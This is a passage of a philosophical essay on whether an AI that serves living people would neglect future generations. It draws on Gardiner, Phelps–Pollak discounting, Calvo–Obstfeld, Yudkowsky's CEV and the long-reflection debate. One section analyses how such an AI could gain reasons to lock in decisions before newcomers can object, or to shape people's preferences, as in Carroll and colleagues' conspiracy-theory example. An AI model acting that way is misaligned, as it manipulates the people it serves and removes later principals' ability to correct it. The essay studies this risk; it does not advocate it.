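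Another commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the launch moved from eight months to eleven years away. By then the risk would be about 6%, and people alive today could still expect to live around a thousand years each. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case in the table the commenter was checking. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people care, even modestly, about those who come after them.

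People disagree about how much those alive today care about the future. Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people have wishes that life-years don't capture, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom's paper considers concern for relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, because young people want their parents to live long enough to benefit. Others in the discussion cite nuclear waste rules that cover risks hundreds of years ahead as evidence of concern for the future. On the opposite side, some cite falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. An intent-aligned AI would have to act on whatever mix of these wishes its principals had, so it would not necessarily follow Bostrom's calculations. But it would have no reason of its own to give the future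 more weight than they did.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper leaves out concern for future generations, which Haggstrom himself feels, and contains "not a word about consent". He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to the age of 1,000. If he is right, asking everybody alive would protect future generations quite well, but only because people alive today happened to be cautious. A majority that preferred the gamble could consent to it on behalf of people who had no say.

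Extinction may also not be the worst outcome. One commenter worries about an AI that successfully serves a few powerful people, who then hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Later generations would still exist, and those born powerless would have good reason to object, but the AI would not serve them.

Bostrom also sees a danger in waiting. If the people in charge always have decades ahead of them, each new group may find its own reasons to postpone the launch, and it may never happen. A postponed launch still leaves the next generation something to decide, but the delay is also final for the 170,000 people who die every day.

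### Whether such effects wash out

An obvious objection is that nobody has ever controlled the distant future. Empires whose rulers expected them to last forever have fallen, and most of their laws have disappeared too. If the effects of our choices fade in the same way, later generations will have their say whatever we do.

MacAskill answers with a roulette wheel. The ball is wildly unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in a slot. A long history of change is therefore weak evidence that change will continue, unless the things that caused it continue too. He thinks that advanced technology could remove most of them:

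| What has upset earlier orders | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Much longer lives, or an AGI that carries on for them |
| Each generation's values differ from the last | Successors designed to agree |
| New inventions shift the balance of power | A point at which there is little left to invent |
| Floods, epidemics and blunders | Far better forecasting and planning |
| Rebellion | Surveillance, and robots that stay loyal |
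| Conquest from outside | One dominant power, or defence that always beats attack |

To last, an order might need to remove nearly all of these causes of change at once. If it had an 80% chance of removing each of the six, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of removing them all would be only 26%. But the outcomes are probably not independent, because a single government with loyal superintelligent AI could greatly weaken all six causes.

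Groups also change when nobody in them dies. People who live for a thousand years will learn things, quarrel and make new alliances, and they may lose interest in their estates. MacAskill accepts that even a dictator might reflect and give up power, though he thinks this is less likely for someone who never has to hear an opposing view. The possibility of such changes is a good reply to the worry about long lives alone, because an AI that follows its principals' current wishes will follow them when they change their minds. The reply is much weaker if the principals have fixed their own preferences, and it has no force against an AGI whose goal is to enforce a text. In any case, newcomers would still have to wait for the original owners to change their minds.

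Even people sympathetic to the argument for lock-in have had doubts about it from the start. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its author's earlier case for societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no detailed technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made a much fuller argument, but it still concerns machines and institutions that nobody has built. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of it for later people to settle.

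Some effects have lasted after the institutions that caused them lost power. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe, and it did not return when the papacy lost most of its medieval power. Human extinction caused by an AI would also be permanent, whatever later happened to the AI.

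Decisions can also do damage long before they stop having effect. If the islanders in Ida's story had somehow entrenched the pumping, and this had lasted only as long as the US Constitution has so far, less than 1% of the water would have been left when the arrangement collapsed.

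## Why each new generation may repeat the bias

Even if people born later can reverse any of the AI's decisions, they may use this power only for themselves. A girl born in 2090 will be a principal all her life, and during that time there will always be people not yet born. If she cares as little about them as her grandparents cared about her before she was born, the AI will neglect people born in 2190 just as it once neglected her. Including people at birth will then have changed whom the AI favours without removing its bias toward people who are alive.

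### Passing costs on

Each generation faces much the same temptations as the one before. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, describes what he calls the *pure intergenerational problem*, which he first set out in a 2003 paper of that name. He imagines generations that never overlap. Each must decide how much to pollute, and pollution gives cheap energy to the people who cause it and harms the people who come later. Two things are then roughly true:

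- Almost every generation would prefer that all generations limit their pollution than that none do.
- Each generation, when its turn comes, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

Suppose polluting gives a generation 2 units of welfare and takes 3 from the next. If every generation pollutes, the first gets 2 and all the others get −1. If none pollutes, they all get 0. But each generation is always 2 units better off if it pollutes, because it can't change what its predecessors did and the harm from its own pollution falls on its successors.

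This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by informing on the other, though both would do better if neither informed. People often escape such dilemmas by agreeing on penalties, or because they expect to deal with each other again. Generations that never meet can't do either. The first generation also has nothing to gain from an agreement, since nobody polluted before it. If it refuses to pollute less, the second has no reason to do so either.

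Giving each generation a say at birth changes none of these numbers. Even if the third generation had complete control of the AI, it would still gain 2 by telling the AI to pollute.

Because of the nonidentity problem, most members of the tenth generation can't prefer less pollution for their own sake. But Gardiner's argument depends only on the kind of judgement that Vera can make about Depletion.

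Gardiner, in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, calls the wider pattern the *tyranny of the contemporary*. Each generation does too much that benefits it now but harms later generations, and makes too few sacrifices for their benefit. The damage accumulates, and eventually a generation may be in such trouble that it can justify harming its successors as self-defence. Later principals could therefore treat the future worse than earlier ones did, and have more justification for doing so.

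Gardiner thinks governments and markets are bad at registering the concern that many of us have for future people, and that this matters more in explaining such behaviour than any ruthlessness or shallow idea of what is good for us that people may have. If he is right, an intent-aligned AI might do better than an elected government, because it could ask people what they want for the year 2190 and act on the answer. But he says how much people care is an empirical matter, and an AI can't act on concern that its principals don't have.

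He also warns that each generation is tempted to describe its situation in ways that excuse it. The belief that newcomers will be able to look after themselves is convenient for the living, which is a good reason to check it carefully.

### Harms that skip a generation

Real generations do overlap, and some philosophers think this gives even purely selfish people a reason to provide for the distant future. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates one such argument, by the philosopher David Gauthier. Your future nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so she will look after you only if you set the money aside for him. The nephew therefore has some power over you, even if you die before he is born.

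Joseph Heath turned this argument into a repeated game in 1997. In Arrhenius's simpler version, four people are alive at any time. Each lives for four periods of twenty years, and in every period the oldest dies and a new person is born. They share a cornfield. If x people help farm it, each helper gets 2x and anyone who shirks gets 2x + 3, so if nobody helps, everyone gets 3.

The oldest always shirks, because nobody can punish them afterwards. If anyone else shirks, all cooperation ends. While cooperation lasts, the three younger people help and get 6 each per period, and the oldest gets 9. Following this pattern for life earns a person 27, compared with 16 for shirking from birth, so self-interest is enough to keep people helping until they are old.

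Now suppose the four people alive in the first period can use a fertiliser that increases their own harvest but ruins the soil from the fifth period onwards, when they will all be dead. Heath argues that using it would still hurt them. Nobody would cooperate in the fifth period, so people in the fourth would have nothing to lose by shirking. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so cooperation would collapse in the first period too.

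But Arrhenius shows that this protection disappears if the soil recovers. Suppose the fertiliser raises the helpers' payoff from 2x to 3x in the first period, the field produces nothing in the fifth, and everything is normal again from the sixth. The youngest person in the fourth period now gets 22 by helping and 14 by shirking, because good harvests follow the bad one. So cooperation survives, and nobody punishes the people who used the fertiliser. In total, those four people gain 10 and the next four lose 18. The people alive in the sixth period can then do the same.

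Everyone in this game takes part from birth, so including them at birth would add nothing. Taking part does not prevent the harm, because the harm lasts only a limited time and arrives after the people who caused it have died. Arrhenius also describes fertilisers that leave later people only just better off cooperating than not. Those people would still cooperate, so they could not credibly threaten to stop.

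Heath suggests choosing among the possible arrangements through an imaginary bargain between generations, which would share the gains fairly. Arrhenius replies that the fair sharing would then come entirely from the bargain and not from anyone's self-interest. Gardiner agrees that overlap doesn't solve the basic problem, and in his chapter *A Contract on Future Generations?* he finds the attempts so far to link generations in a chain inadequate. AI could weaken the chain further. Suppose you save for a nephew so that he will look after your daughter. If a machine can look after her instead, you no longer need to save for him.

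Long delays are common. Gardiner cites the climate scientist David Archer's estimate that between 17% and 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. Most of the people this carbon affects will never have met anyone who burned the fuel, or anyone who knew someone who did.

### Wanting one's successors to be generous

Selfishness isn't necessary for the bias to repeat itself. The economists Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, modelled a line of generations that all care about their descendants but care more about themselves. If u(t) is how well generation t lives, that generation tries to maximise

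u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

The number δ sets how quickly concern fades from one later generation to the next, and β is the weight a generation gives to all of its successors compared with itself. If β is 1, the generation favors itself only through this steady fading. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, also credit the formula to a 1997 paper by David Laibson, who applied it to individuals. Someone who always plans to start saving next month treats their future selves much as Phelps and Pollak's generations treat their descendants.

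Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Generation 1 is considering a sea wall that would lower Generation 2's welfare by three units when it is built and prevent a loss of four units for Generation 3. Generation 1 values this plan at 0.5 × (−3 + 4) = +0.5, so it tells the AI to build the wall in thirty years. By then, Generation 2 is in charge and values the same plan at −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1, so it tells the AI to cancel the wall.

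The two generations have exactly the same values, and neither has made a mistake or learned anything new. They disagree because Generation 2 would have to pay for the wall. Generation 2 would be glad for Generation 3 to build a wall for Generation 4, but Generation 3 will cancel that wall for the same reason. Because every generation thinks the next one should build a wall, no generation builds one.

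If Generation 1 had made its instruction irrevocable, Generation 3 would have had its wall. Giving Generation 2 full control of the AI instead leaves Generation 3 worse off. Binding one generation can therefore protect the one after it, which is awkward for anyone who thinks, like Jefferson, that no generation may bind the next.

But Generation 1 isn't a reliable guardian either. If it had to build the wall itself, it would refuse for the same reason as Generation 2. It would also bind its successors for its own benefit. A scheme that gave Generation 1 two units and left Generation 2 three units worse off would be worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 to Generation 1, exactly as much as the wall. An AI that made all the plans Generation 1 favours irrevocable would carry out this scheme as well as the wall.

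A generation may have good reasons for a β below 1. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) considers what would happen if people gave all generations equal weight. In a simple growth model with his estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value to people, each generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income. Arrow finds this unacceptable, so he revives Phelps and Pollak's approach, in which generations recognise a duty to treat everyone equally but don't feel bound to sacrifice themselves completely to it. Each would like all future generations to count equally, but their choices together discount the future.

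Small exceptions that each generation makes for itself can add up. Suppose a society like Howarth's lives on corn, with β at 0.5, δ at 0.8, and welfare that rises with the logarithm of what people eat. Each generation plants two-thirds of its corn (βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)) but wants every later generation to plant four-fifths. After ten generations, the stock is about a sixth of what it would have been if they had all planted four-fifths.

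### Verdicts that change when people are born

An AI that counts living people equally and ignores everyone else will also reverse its decisions, even though it always serves its current principals faithfully. It is indifferent to the sea wall while only Generation 1 is alive, because the wall affects nobody it counts. Once Generation 2 has replaced Generation 1, the AI opposes the wall, which would leave its principals three units worse off. Generation 3 would gain four units from a wall, but by the time its members are the principals, it is too late for Generation 2 to build one.

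When generations overlap, a reversal can also help newcomers. Suppose a hundred people ask the AI for a pension scheme that starts in thirty years. Sixty of them will live long enough to receive it, and each will gain three units. Sixty people born in the meantime will pay for it and lose five units each. Because the payers don't exist yet, the AI counts only the gain of 180 units and agrees. Thirty years later, it also counts their loss of 300 units and cancels the scheme.

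Cancelling the scheme spares the newcomers an unfair bill, which someone who defends inclusion at birth will welcome. But the scheme worked exactly as the AI predicted, so the AI could have foreseen the cancellation from the beginning. Sixty elderly people have relied for thirty years on a pension that the AI was never going to pay. It would have been better to consider the newcomers when the hundred first asked.

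Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if the planner will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1985) investigates how a planner can avoid this when new people keep being born.

Their result is easiest to see when the planner already cares about unborn people. Suppose people live for two periods, and everyone at birth gives their old age half as much weight as their youth. The planner wants to respect this and to count all generations equally. Next period, the planner will have 90 tonnes of corn to divide between today's young, who will then be old, and the newborn. If welfare again rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner sets aside 30 tonnes for the old and 60 for the newborn.

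When the next period arrives, it may seem natural to consider everyone's remaining life from the present. The old people's welfare then gets full weight because they are experiencing it now. The planner divides the corn equally, 45 tonnes each, and the newcomers lose 15 tonnes as soon as they are born.

Calvo and Obstfeld avoid this by measuring everyone's welfare from their date of birth, whether or not they have been born yet. The old people's second period keeps its half weight, and the division stays at 30 and 60. Calvo and Obstfeld admit that measuring living people's welfare from a past date may seem unnatural. But unless the planner treats the living and the unborn the same way, it will want to change its plans for people once they exist.

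The planner may still give later generations less weight, as long as the discount depends only on when people are born and grows at a constant rate. Being born must not change how much a person counts compared with anyone else. For example, someone born in 2090 could count for 90% as much as someone born in 2060, but this ratio must be the same in 2030, when neither exists, as in 2100, when both do.

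Inclusion at birth breaks this rule, because the AI gives each person no weight until birth and full weight afterwards. Phelps and Pollak's generations also break it. With the numbers in the sea wall example, Generation 1 gives Generations 2 and 3 equal weight, but Generation 2 gives itself twice as much weight as it gives Generation 3.

An AI could follow the rule by giving unborn people weight from the start. It could also be consistent by never accepting new principals. If it only ever served and cared about the original ten billion people, no birth would make it reverse a decision. Consistency therefore does not guarantee fairness. A planner that discounted people by 5% for every year between their births would also be consistent, but it would still neglect the distant future in the way that Parfit objected to.

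Even the right weights may not be enough. In the published version, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (1988), Calvo and Obstfeld give an example of a government that must charge everyone alive the same fixed tax. The ideal plan generally requires different taxes at different ages, so this government can't carry it out exactly and may later want to change course. An AI that had to treat all its principals the same regardless of age might have the same problem. The 1985 model also takes the number of births as given, so it doesn't show how much weight an AI should give people who will exist only under Settlement.

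### Settling matters before the target changes

If an AI can foresee that new principals will reverse a decision, it may have a reason to stop them. Suppose its goal is to satisfy Generation 1, for whom the sea wall is worth +0.5 if Generation 2 builds it and nothing if Generation 2 cancels it. The AI should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.5 of Generation 1's satisfaction for a contract that Generation 2 can't break. This holds even if the AI has no goal of gaining power or harming Generation 2, because by Generation 1's standards a cancellation is one way the plan could fail, as a shortage of concrete would be.

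Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a similar problem for a single person. In their model, an AI's actions can affect how a person's preferences change over time. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this at −100 the first time, but once he has been converted, he rates each further time at +100.

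What the AI does depends on which of Bob's preferences it tries to satisfy. If it adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a positive total by the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). If it sticks to the preferences he had at the start, it will leave him alone unless he started as a conspiracy theorist, in which case it will keep him one and convert him again if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Regularly asking Bob for his latest preferences may not help, since a converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

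Births can change an AI's target just as Bob's conversion does, although the new preferences belong to new people. If the AI sticks to its first principals' preferences, it has a reason to settle decisions before newcomers get a vote, or to raise newcomers to share those preferences. If it tries to satisfy whoever its principals are at each moment, and adds up the results over a long period, it has a reason to make future principals easy to please, for instance by filling the estates with people who love estates.

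An AI that aimed only to satisfy its principals today would have no reason to plan either of these things. But short-sightedness isn't a complete solution. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a short-sighted system will choose clickbait because it gets attention immediately, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it because it loses people's trust later. A short-sighted AI also has no reason to hesitate if today's principals ask for something irreversible.

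Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Some reward the AI for influencing people in ways they may not want, and others are so cautious that the AI often does nothing. One cautious objective requires an action to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Applying the same test to generations would rule out the sea wall, because the wall would make Generation 2 worse off.

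These results come from simplified models and show which behaviour would score best under each objective. They don't predict what any particular AI will do, and an AI with a reason to settle matters early may be unable to. But the problem can arise even in a well-built AI. The assistants that Tomašev and colleagues modelled held people back because they updated too slowly, whereas an AI that represented its current principals perfectly could have a reason to delay updating.

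### More generous principals and more flexible AIs

More concern for descendants would help. In the sea wall example, Generation 2 accepts the cost if β is above 0.75. Economists have studied how large β is for real people, partly through laboratory games between generations.

The result also depends on how each generation's concern for later ones is structured. Passmore's chain of love works differently from Phelps and Pollak's formula. Suppose each generation gives its children's overall welfare a weight of *a*, and that welfare includes the children's concern for their own children. The next generation then gets a weight of *a*, the one after gets *a*², and so on. Because this discount is steady, Generations 1 and 2 always agree about the wall. If *a* is 0.8, Generation 1 values the wall at +0.16 and Generation 2 values it at +0.2, so it gets built. If *a* is 0.5, the values are −0.5 and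 −1, and nobody plans it.

The chain of love therefore prevents reversals but can still leave distant generations neglected. Even when a is 0.8, the living give people ten generations away only about a tenth of the weight they give themselves.

Another way to get the wall built is to make the people who benefit pay for it. Generation 2 could cover the cost as a loan, and Generation 3 could repay it 3.5 units while both are alive. Each would gain half a unit. Madison defended some public debts for a similar reason. But once the wall is built, Generation 3 would gain more by refusing to pay and keeping all four units. If Generation 3 can tell the AI to cancel the debt, Generation 2 has good reason not to lend. The plan works only if Generation 3 feels obliged to pay or something stops it from refusing.

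Builders could also try to make an AI that doesn't treat a change of principals as a failure. It would follow Generation 1's instructions until Generation 2 withdrew them, and would do nothing to prevent that. This would remove the AI's own reason to settle matters early, but Generation 1 could still order it to make a decision irrevocable. The builders could have it refuse such orders, but then it would refuse to make the sea wall irrevocable as well as the scheme that benefits Generation 1 and harms Generation 2. When Generation 2 told it to cancel the wall, it would do so, and Generation 3 would be flooded.

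## Predicting later objections and keeping choices open

By the time Ida turned twenty and stopped the pumping, about a third of the water was gone. An AI that could predict her vote might have left the pumps off from the start. One possible repair for inclusion at birth, then, is for the AI to act now on the objections its later principals would raise. Another, which needs no predictions, is for today's principals to make their decisions temporary, so that people born later find most of the important choices still open.

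### Acting on objections before anyone makes them

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) contains a version of the first repair, although it starts only from people who already exist. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to look ahead for things that people would come to regard with horror, as we now regard slavery. His rule was "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He complained that everyone else's proposals for an AI's morals had no way out if those morals turned out to be wrong.

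In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he gets A, he will wish he had chosen B, and if he gets B, he will be satisfied. An AI that can predict both reactions can use them to choose his box. Reactions don't always settle the choice, though. Someone might not want a banana if they got one, and complain bitterly if they didn't. Yudkowsky calls this *muddle*.

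He also thought the AI should treat warnings and requests differently. If our much wiser future selves would tell us to stop something, the AI should listen carefully. If they would tell us to do some specific thing that we can't understand, it should want far more certainty and agreement first. (He dropped this from the AI's starting design while he was still writing the essay, because he feared that needing so much agreement would make the design too hard to improve.)

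Applying the rule to people who have not been born goes further than applying it to Fred, whose later self is still the same person, but it is easy in cases like Ida's. Ida will exist whatever the islanders decide, and the AI doesn't need a theory of population ethics to know that she will want water. If the islanders ask it to sell the whole reserve under a contract that nobody can cancel, it can foresee her objection and refuse. So this repair answers the worry about decisions that become final before newcomers can take part, at least when the same newcomers will arrive whatever is decided.

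An AI could also consider the objections of several generations at once. Generation 2 would object to paying for the sea wall, and Generation 3 would object to the flood if there were no wall. Since the wall costs Generation 2 three units and saves Generation 3 four, an AI that weighed the two objections equally would build it. But once Generation 2 is in charge, it will tell the AI to stop, and if the AI keeps building, it is no longer doing what its principals want. The repair therefore corrects a generation's bias toward itself only if the AI's predictions can sometimes override the instructions of the people in charge, and an intent-aligned AI will allow this only for as long as those people agree to it.

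Living people may also want to check the predictions before the AI acts on them. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He then asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thought that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge alive today might similarly veto a future that its inhabitants would have good reason to like.

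### Objections that depend on the answer

This rule is circular because the AI must know who would object to a plan before choosing it, but who objects will depend partly on what the AI does. Yudkowsky expected the AI's choices to be among the major forces shaping the future. He wanted to prevent "an infinite recursion", but admitted that he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem".

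In the same essay, he discussed how an AI could learn what people consider wise. He wrote that the evaluation can't be recursive but can "iterate into a steady state". In the present case, the AI would draft a plan, predict the objections, revise the plan to meet them, and repeat until a draft provoked no more objections.

Suppose the AI drafts a plan in which a share *s* of the star systems will have towns, and predicts that people who grow up under it will want the share to be 0.3 + 0.5*s*. If the first draft has no towns, those people will want 30%. If the AI changes the plan to 30%, they will want 45%, then 52.5%, and the plan eventually settles at 60%. A first draft with towns everywhere leads to 80%, then 70%, and eventually 60% as well. The plan and the predicted wishes depend on each other, but this does no harm here because the AI reaches the same answer wherever it starts.

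But people often like what they grew up with. Suppose that everyone who grows up with towns in fewer than half the systems will want them in 10%, and that everyone else will want them in 90%. A first draft of 20% then settles at 10%, and a first draft of 60% settles at 90%. Nobody would object to either result, and the first draft alone determines which one the AI reaches.

Yudkowsky expected that something like this might happen. He thought the AI could check whether one possible end point obviously stood out as best, based on what humane philosophers might think of them. If several were good enough by their own standards, his answer was "okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live, since a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect the distant future just as much. This attitude is sensible for most differences between pleasant societies, but it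 is harder to accept when one end point contains a thousand times as many people as another.

The AI could also remove an objection by changing the people instead of the plan, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge an AI only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences, we can't tell whether it respects them or has shaped what they want. Predicting those preferences doesn't solve this problem.

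### When every population accepts the decision that created it

Population choices make the difficulty much worse because they determine who will exist to object. Let P(d) be everyone who will exist if the AI makes decision d. Under the first repair, the AI avoids d if people in P(d) would object to it. In a same-people choice, P(d) is the same for every option, so the AI can compare how the same group would react to each option.

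With Estates and Settlement, the two groups are almost entirely different. Apart from the few people who would exist under both plans, everyone owes their existence to the plan the AI picks, so if their lives are good, they have no self-interested complaint about it.

| Choice | If the AI picks the first option | If it picks the second | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A or box B | Fred objects | Fred is satisfied | Pick B |
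| A banana or no banana | The person objects | The person objects | Weigh the objections |
| Estates or Settlement | The people it creates accept it | The people it creates accept it | The predictions don't settle it |

If each P(d) would accept d, the AI can't use predicted acceptance to choose between decisions. The circle also disappears, but only because every draft is already a steady state. The people created by whichever plan the AI considers first won't object to it, so the AI will have no reason to revise it. That first plan will presumably be Estates, because that is what the living asked for.

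Including the people who would exist under both plans again makes the problem worse. Most of them are the ten billion, who slightly prefer Estates. They are the only people who would object to Settlement in their own interest, so the predicted objections now favour Estates. Even after predicting objections centuries ahead, the AI ends up with the same preference it was supposed to be checking.

The repair does help people whose lives would not be worth living. An AI that predicts they would object can avoid creating them, whereas inclusion at birth gives them a vote only once they are suffering. But it isn't clear how many predicted objections should be enough to reject a plan. If one is enough, the AI will reject both plans, because some of the trillion people under Estates will surely have terrible lives, and the only safe plan will be to have no more children. Giving warnings priority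 over requests also favors having no more children, because possible people who would suffer can supply a warning, while those who would be happy can supply only a request to exist.

A better version would predict moral judgements as well as complaints. The AI could predict which plan the people living under each one would judge better after careful reflection. If both populations would choose Settlement, their agreement would be a reason to choose it, even though nobody under Estates was harmed. If each population would choose the plan that created it, their judgements wouldn't help the AI decide. This second result is fairly likely because people love their own children and homes.

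### Representatives for people who may never live

To show what happens when somebody tries to break the tie, Tännsjö imagines a choice between policy A, which leads to ten billion very happy people, and policy B, which leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Representatives report what these future people think.

If the representatives speak only for the people who will actually exist, they will approve of whichever policy we choose. The ten billion people who exist under A will be glad we chose A, and the eleven billion who exist under B will be glad we chose B. This seems to mean we may do as we like, which Tännsjö thinks is the wrong answer.

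He then gives representatives to everyone who might exist under either policy. If each possible person has one vote, B wins by eleven billion to ten, a result he finds even worse.

Finally, he weights the votes by how much each person has at stake, counting never existing as zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a life under A is worth 80 and a life under B is worth 1. The people of A now have 800 billion votes and the people of B have 11 billion, so A wins. But if a third policy, C, would create a trillion people with lives worth 1, it would get a trillion votes and beat A. Parfit called this kind of result the *repugnant conclusion*: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

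The same result holds for any numbers. Someone who would exist only under A has as many votes for A as their life is worth. Someone who would exist under both policies votes for the better of their two lives, with as many votes as the difference between them. Someone whose life would be worth less than nothing votes against the policy that creates them. The votes for A minus the votes for B therefore equal the total welfare under A minus the total welfare under B. The policy with the greater total always wins, so this way of voting is just total utilitarianism.

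The AI could count in other ways, and each of them gives the verdicts of some theory about populations:

| What the AI counts | A: 10 billion at 80 | B: 11 billion at 1 | C: 1 trillion at 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 11 billion | 1 trillion | C |
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 11 billion | 1 trillion | C |
| Total welfare above a level of 5 | 750 billion | −44 billion | −4 trillion | A |
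| Average welfare | 80 | 1 | 1 | A |

Tännsjö mentions that some people would give less weight to interests in lives below a certain level, and others would give more weight to people who are worse off. He replies that such adjustments come from special moral outlooks, which have no place in a democracy that simply adds up interests. But his own baseline also comes from a moral outlook, because it counts a life worth 1 as a gain of 1 over never existing, which Narveson would refuse to do.

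Tännsjö accepts the repugnant conclusion but prefers his epistemic model of democracy to these imaginary elections. Any tie-breaker is itself a theory of which population is better, so even if an AI predicted every reaction perfectly, somebody would still have to choose a row of the table. Acting on predicted objections therefore does very little to solve the problem that people cannot easily object to the choice that led to their existence.

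### Decisions with an expiry date

Yudkowsky thought that where the AI couldn't predict what people would come to want, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Other writers have made this their main aim. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill suggests making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, with a clause requiring people to reauthorise them after, say, twenty years. The clause could also set the limit in "subjective" time, so that a law expired after a certain amount of computation. This would matter if digital minds could have several generations' worth of arguments in a year.

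MacAskill's example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

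MacAskill thinks this approach suits questions that we aren't yet wise enough to answer, such as what rights AIs should have and how people should use space. He thinks the likely rule for space at the moment is "seizers keepers". He would like to delay large-scale settlement and mining, perhaps through a treaty that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's. Any new space law could also make claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, because few governments expect rapid settlement within the next few decades. Once they do expect it, there may be only a few years left to reach an agreement.

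He presents these as early ideas, many of which may be mistaken, and he thinks the world probably won't choose to delay. But the ten billion could easily write an expiry date into Estates. The AI could lease each person their holding for twenty years at a time instead of giving it to them for ever. When a lease ended, whoever was a principal at that time would decide what to do next.

The effect of the leases would depend largely on how quickly the principals changed. If people vote from eighteen and die at eighty in a stable population, about a third of the voters will be new when the first leases end, and nearly all will be new after sixty years. If people live for 1,400 years on average, fewer than 2% of the original voters will have died by the first renewal, and the survivors will be voting on whether to keep their own estates. The AI would also have to keep control of the estates' defences,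 or leaseholders could refuse to leave.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for keeping choices open, from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, is much more ambitious. Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach *existential security*, where the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. They then spend a long time working out what they want, which Ord calls the *Long Reflection*, and only afterwards try to achieve it. In Ord's view, they needn't settle every detail, but they should be confident of the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible. *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the book at length and then attacks the proposal.

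MacAskill has promoted the same idea. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which he imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable before anyone moves to the stars. He compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity has half a billion years left on Earth, 10,000 years is proportionally the same as fourteen hours in an eighty-year life.

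In one of these interviews, MacAskill also considers dividing the universe equally among ten billion living people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade, which is very similar to Estates. He thinks this would turn out quite well, but he worries that there may be a correct answer about what to do with the universe and that many of the owners may miss it.

Nate Soares, of the research institute that published Yudkowsky's essay, makes a related case in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks a small group of AI developers may have to act drastically to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. But he thinks it would be terrible if that group, or even everyone alive, then fixed the future according to their own morals, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago. He argues that people should end the period of acute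 danger before making any lasting decisions, then take as long as they need to reflect, though he would prefer a short reflection if it was enough. He suggests that AIs and digital copies of people might do much of the thinking quickly.

Soares and Ord both put safety first and reflection second. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status, and that more time to think will not be enough to fix these flaws. Until people have corrected most of them, they could go permanently wrong during the reflection, or end it early in the mistaken belief that they had finished. Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He wants to continue the messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics and religion,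 and fears that formalising it too much could trap people in a mistake.

Somebody would still have to protect this process from people who wanted to end it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) now treats the long reflection as one example of a broader aim, a society that can steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. Its provisional list of what such a society needs includes a wide range of possible futures and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. So even people who want to leave nearly everything open must make at least one decision that is hard to reverse. That may be justified if the decision still leaves later people many choices. For example, a rule that nobody may seize a star system leaves them far more to decide than a rule about who owns each one.

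### What waiting decides

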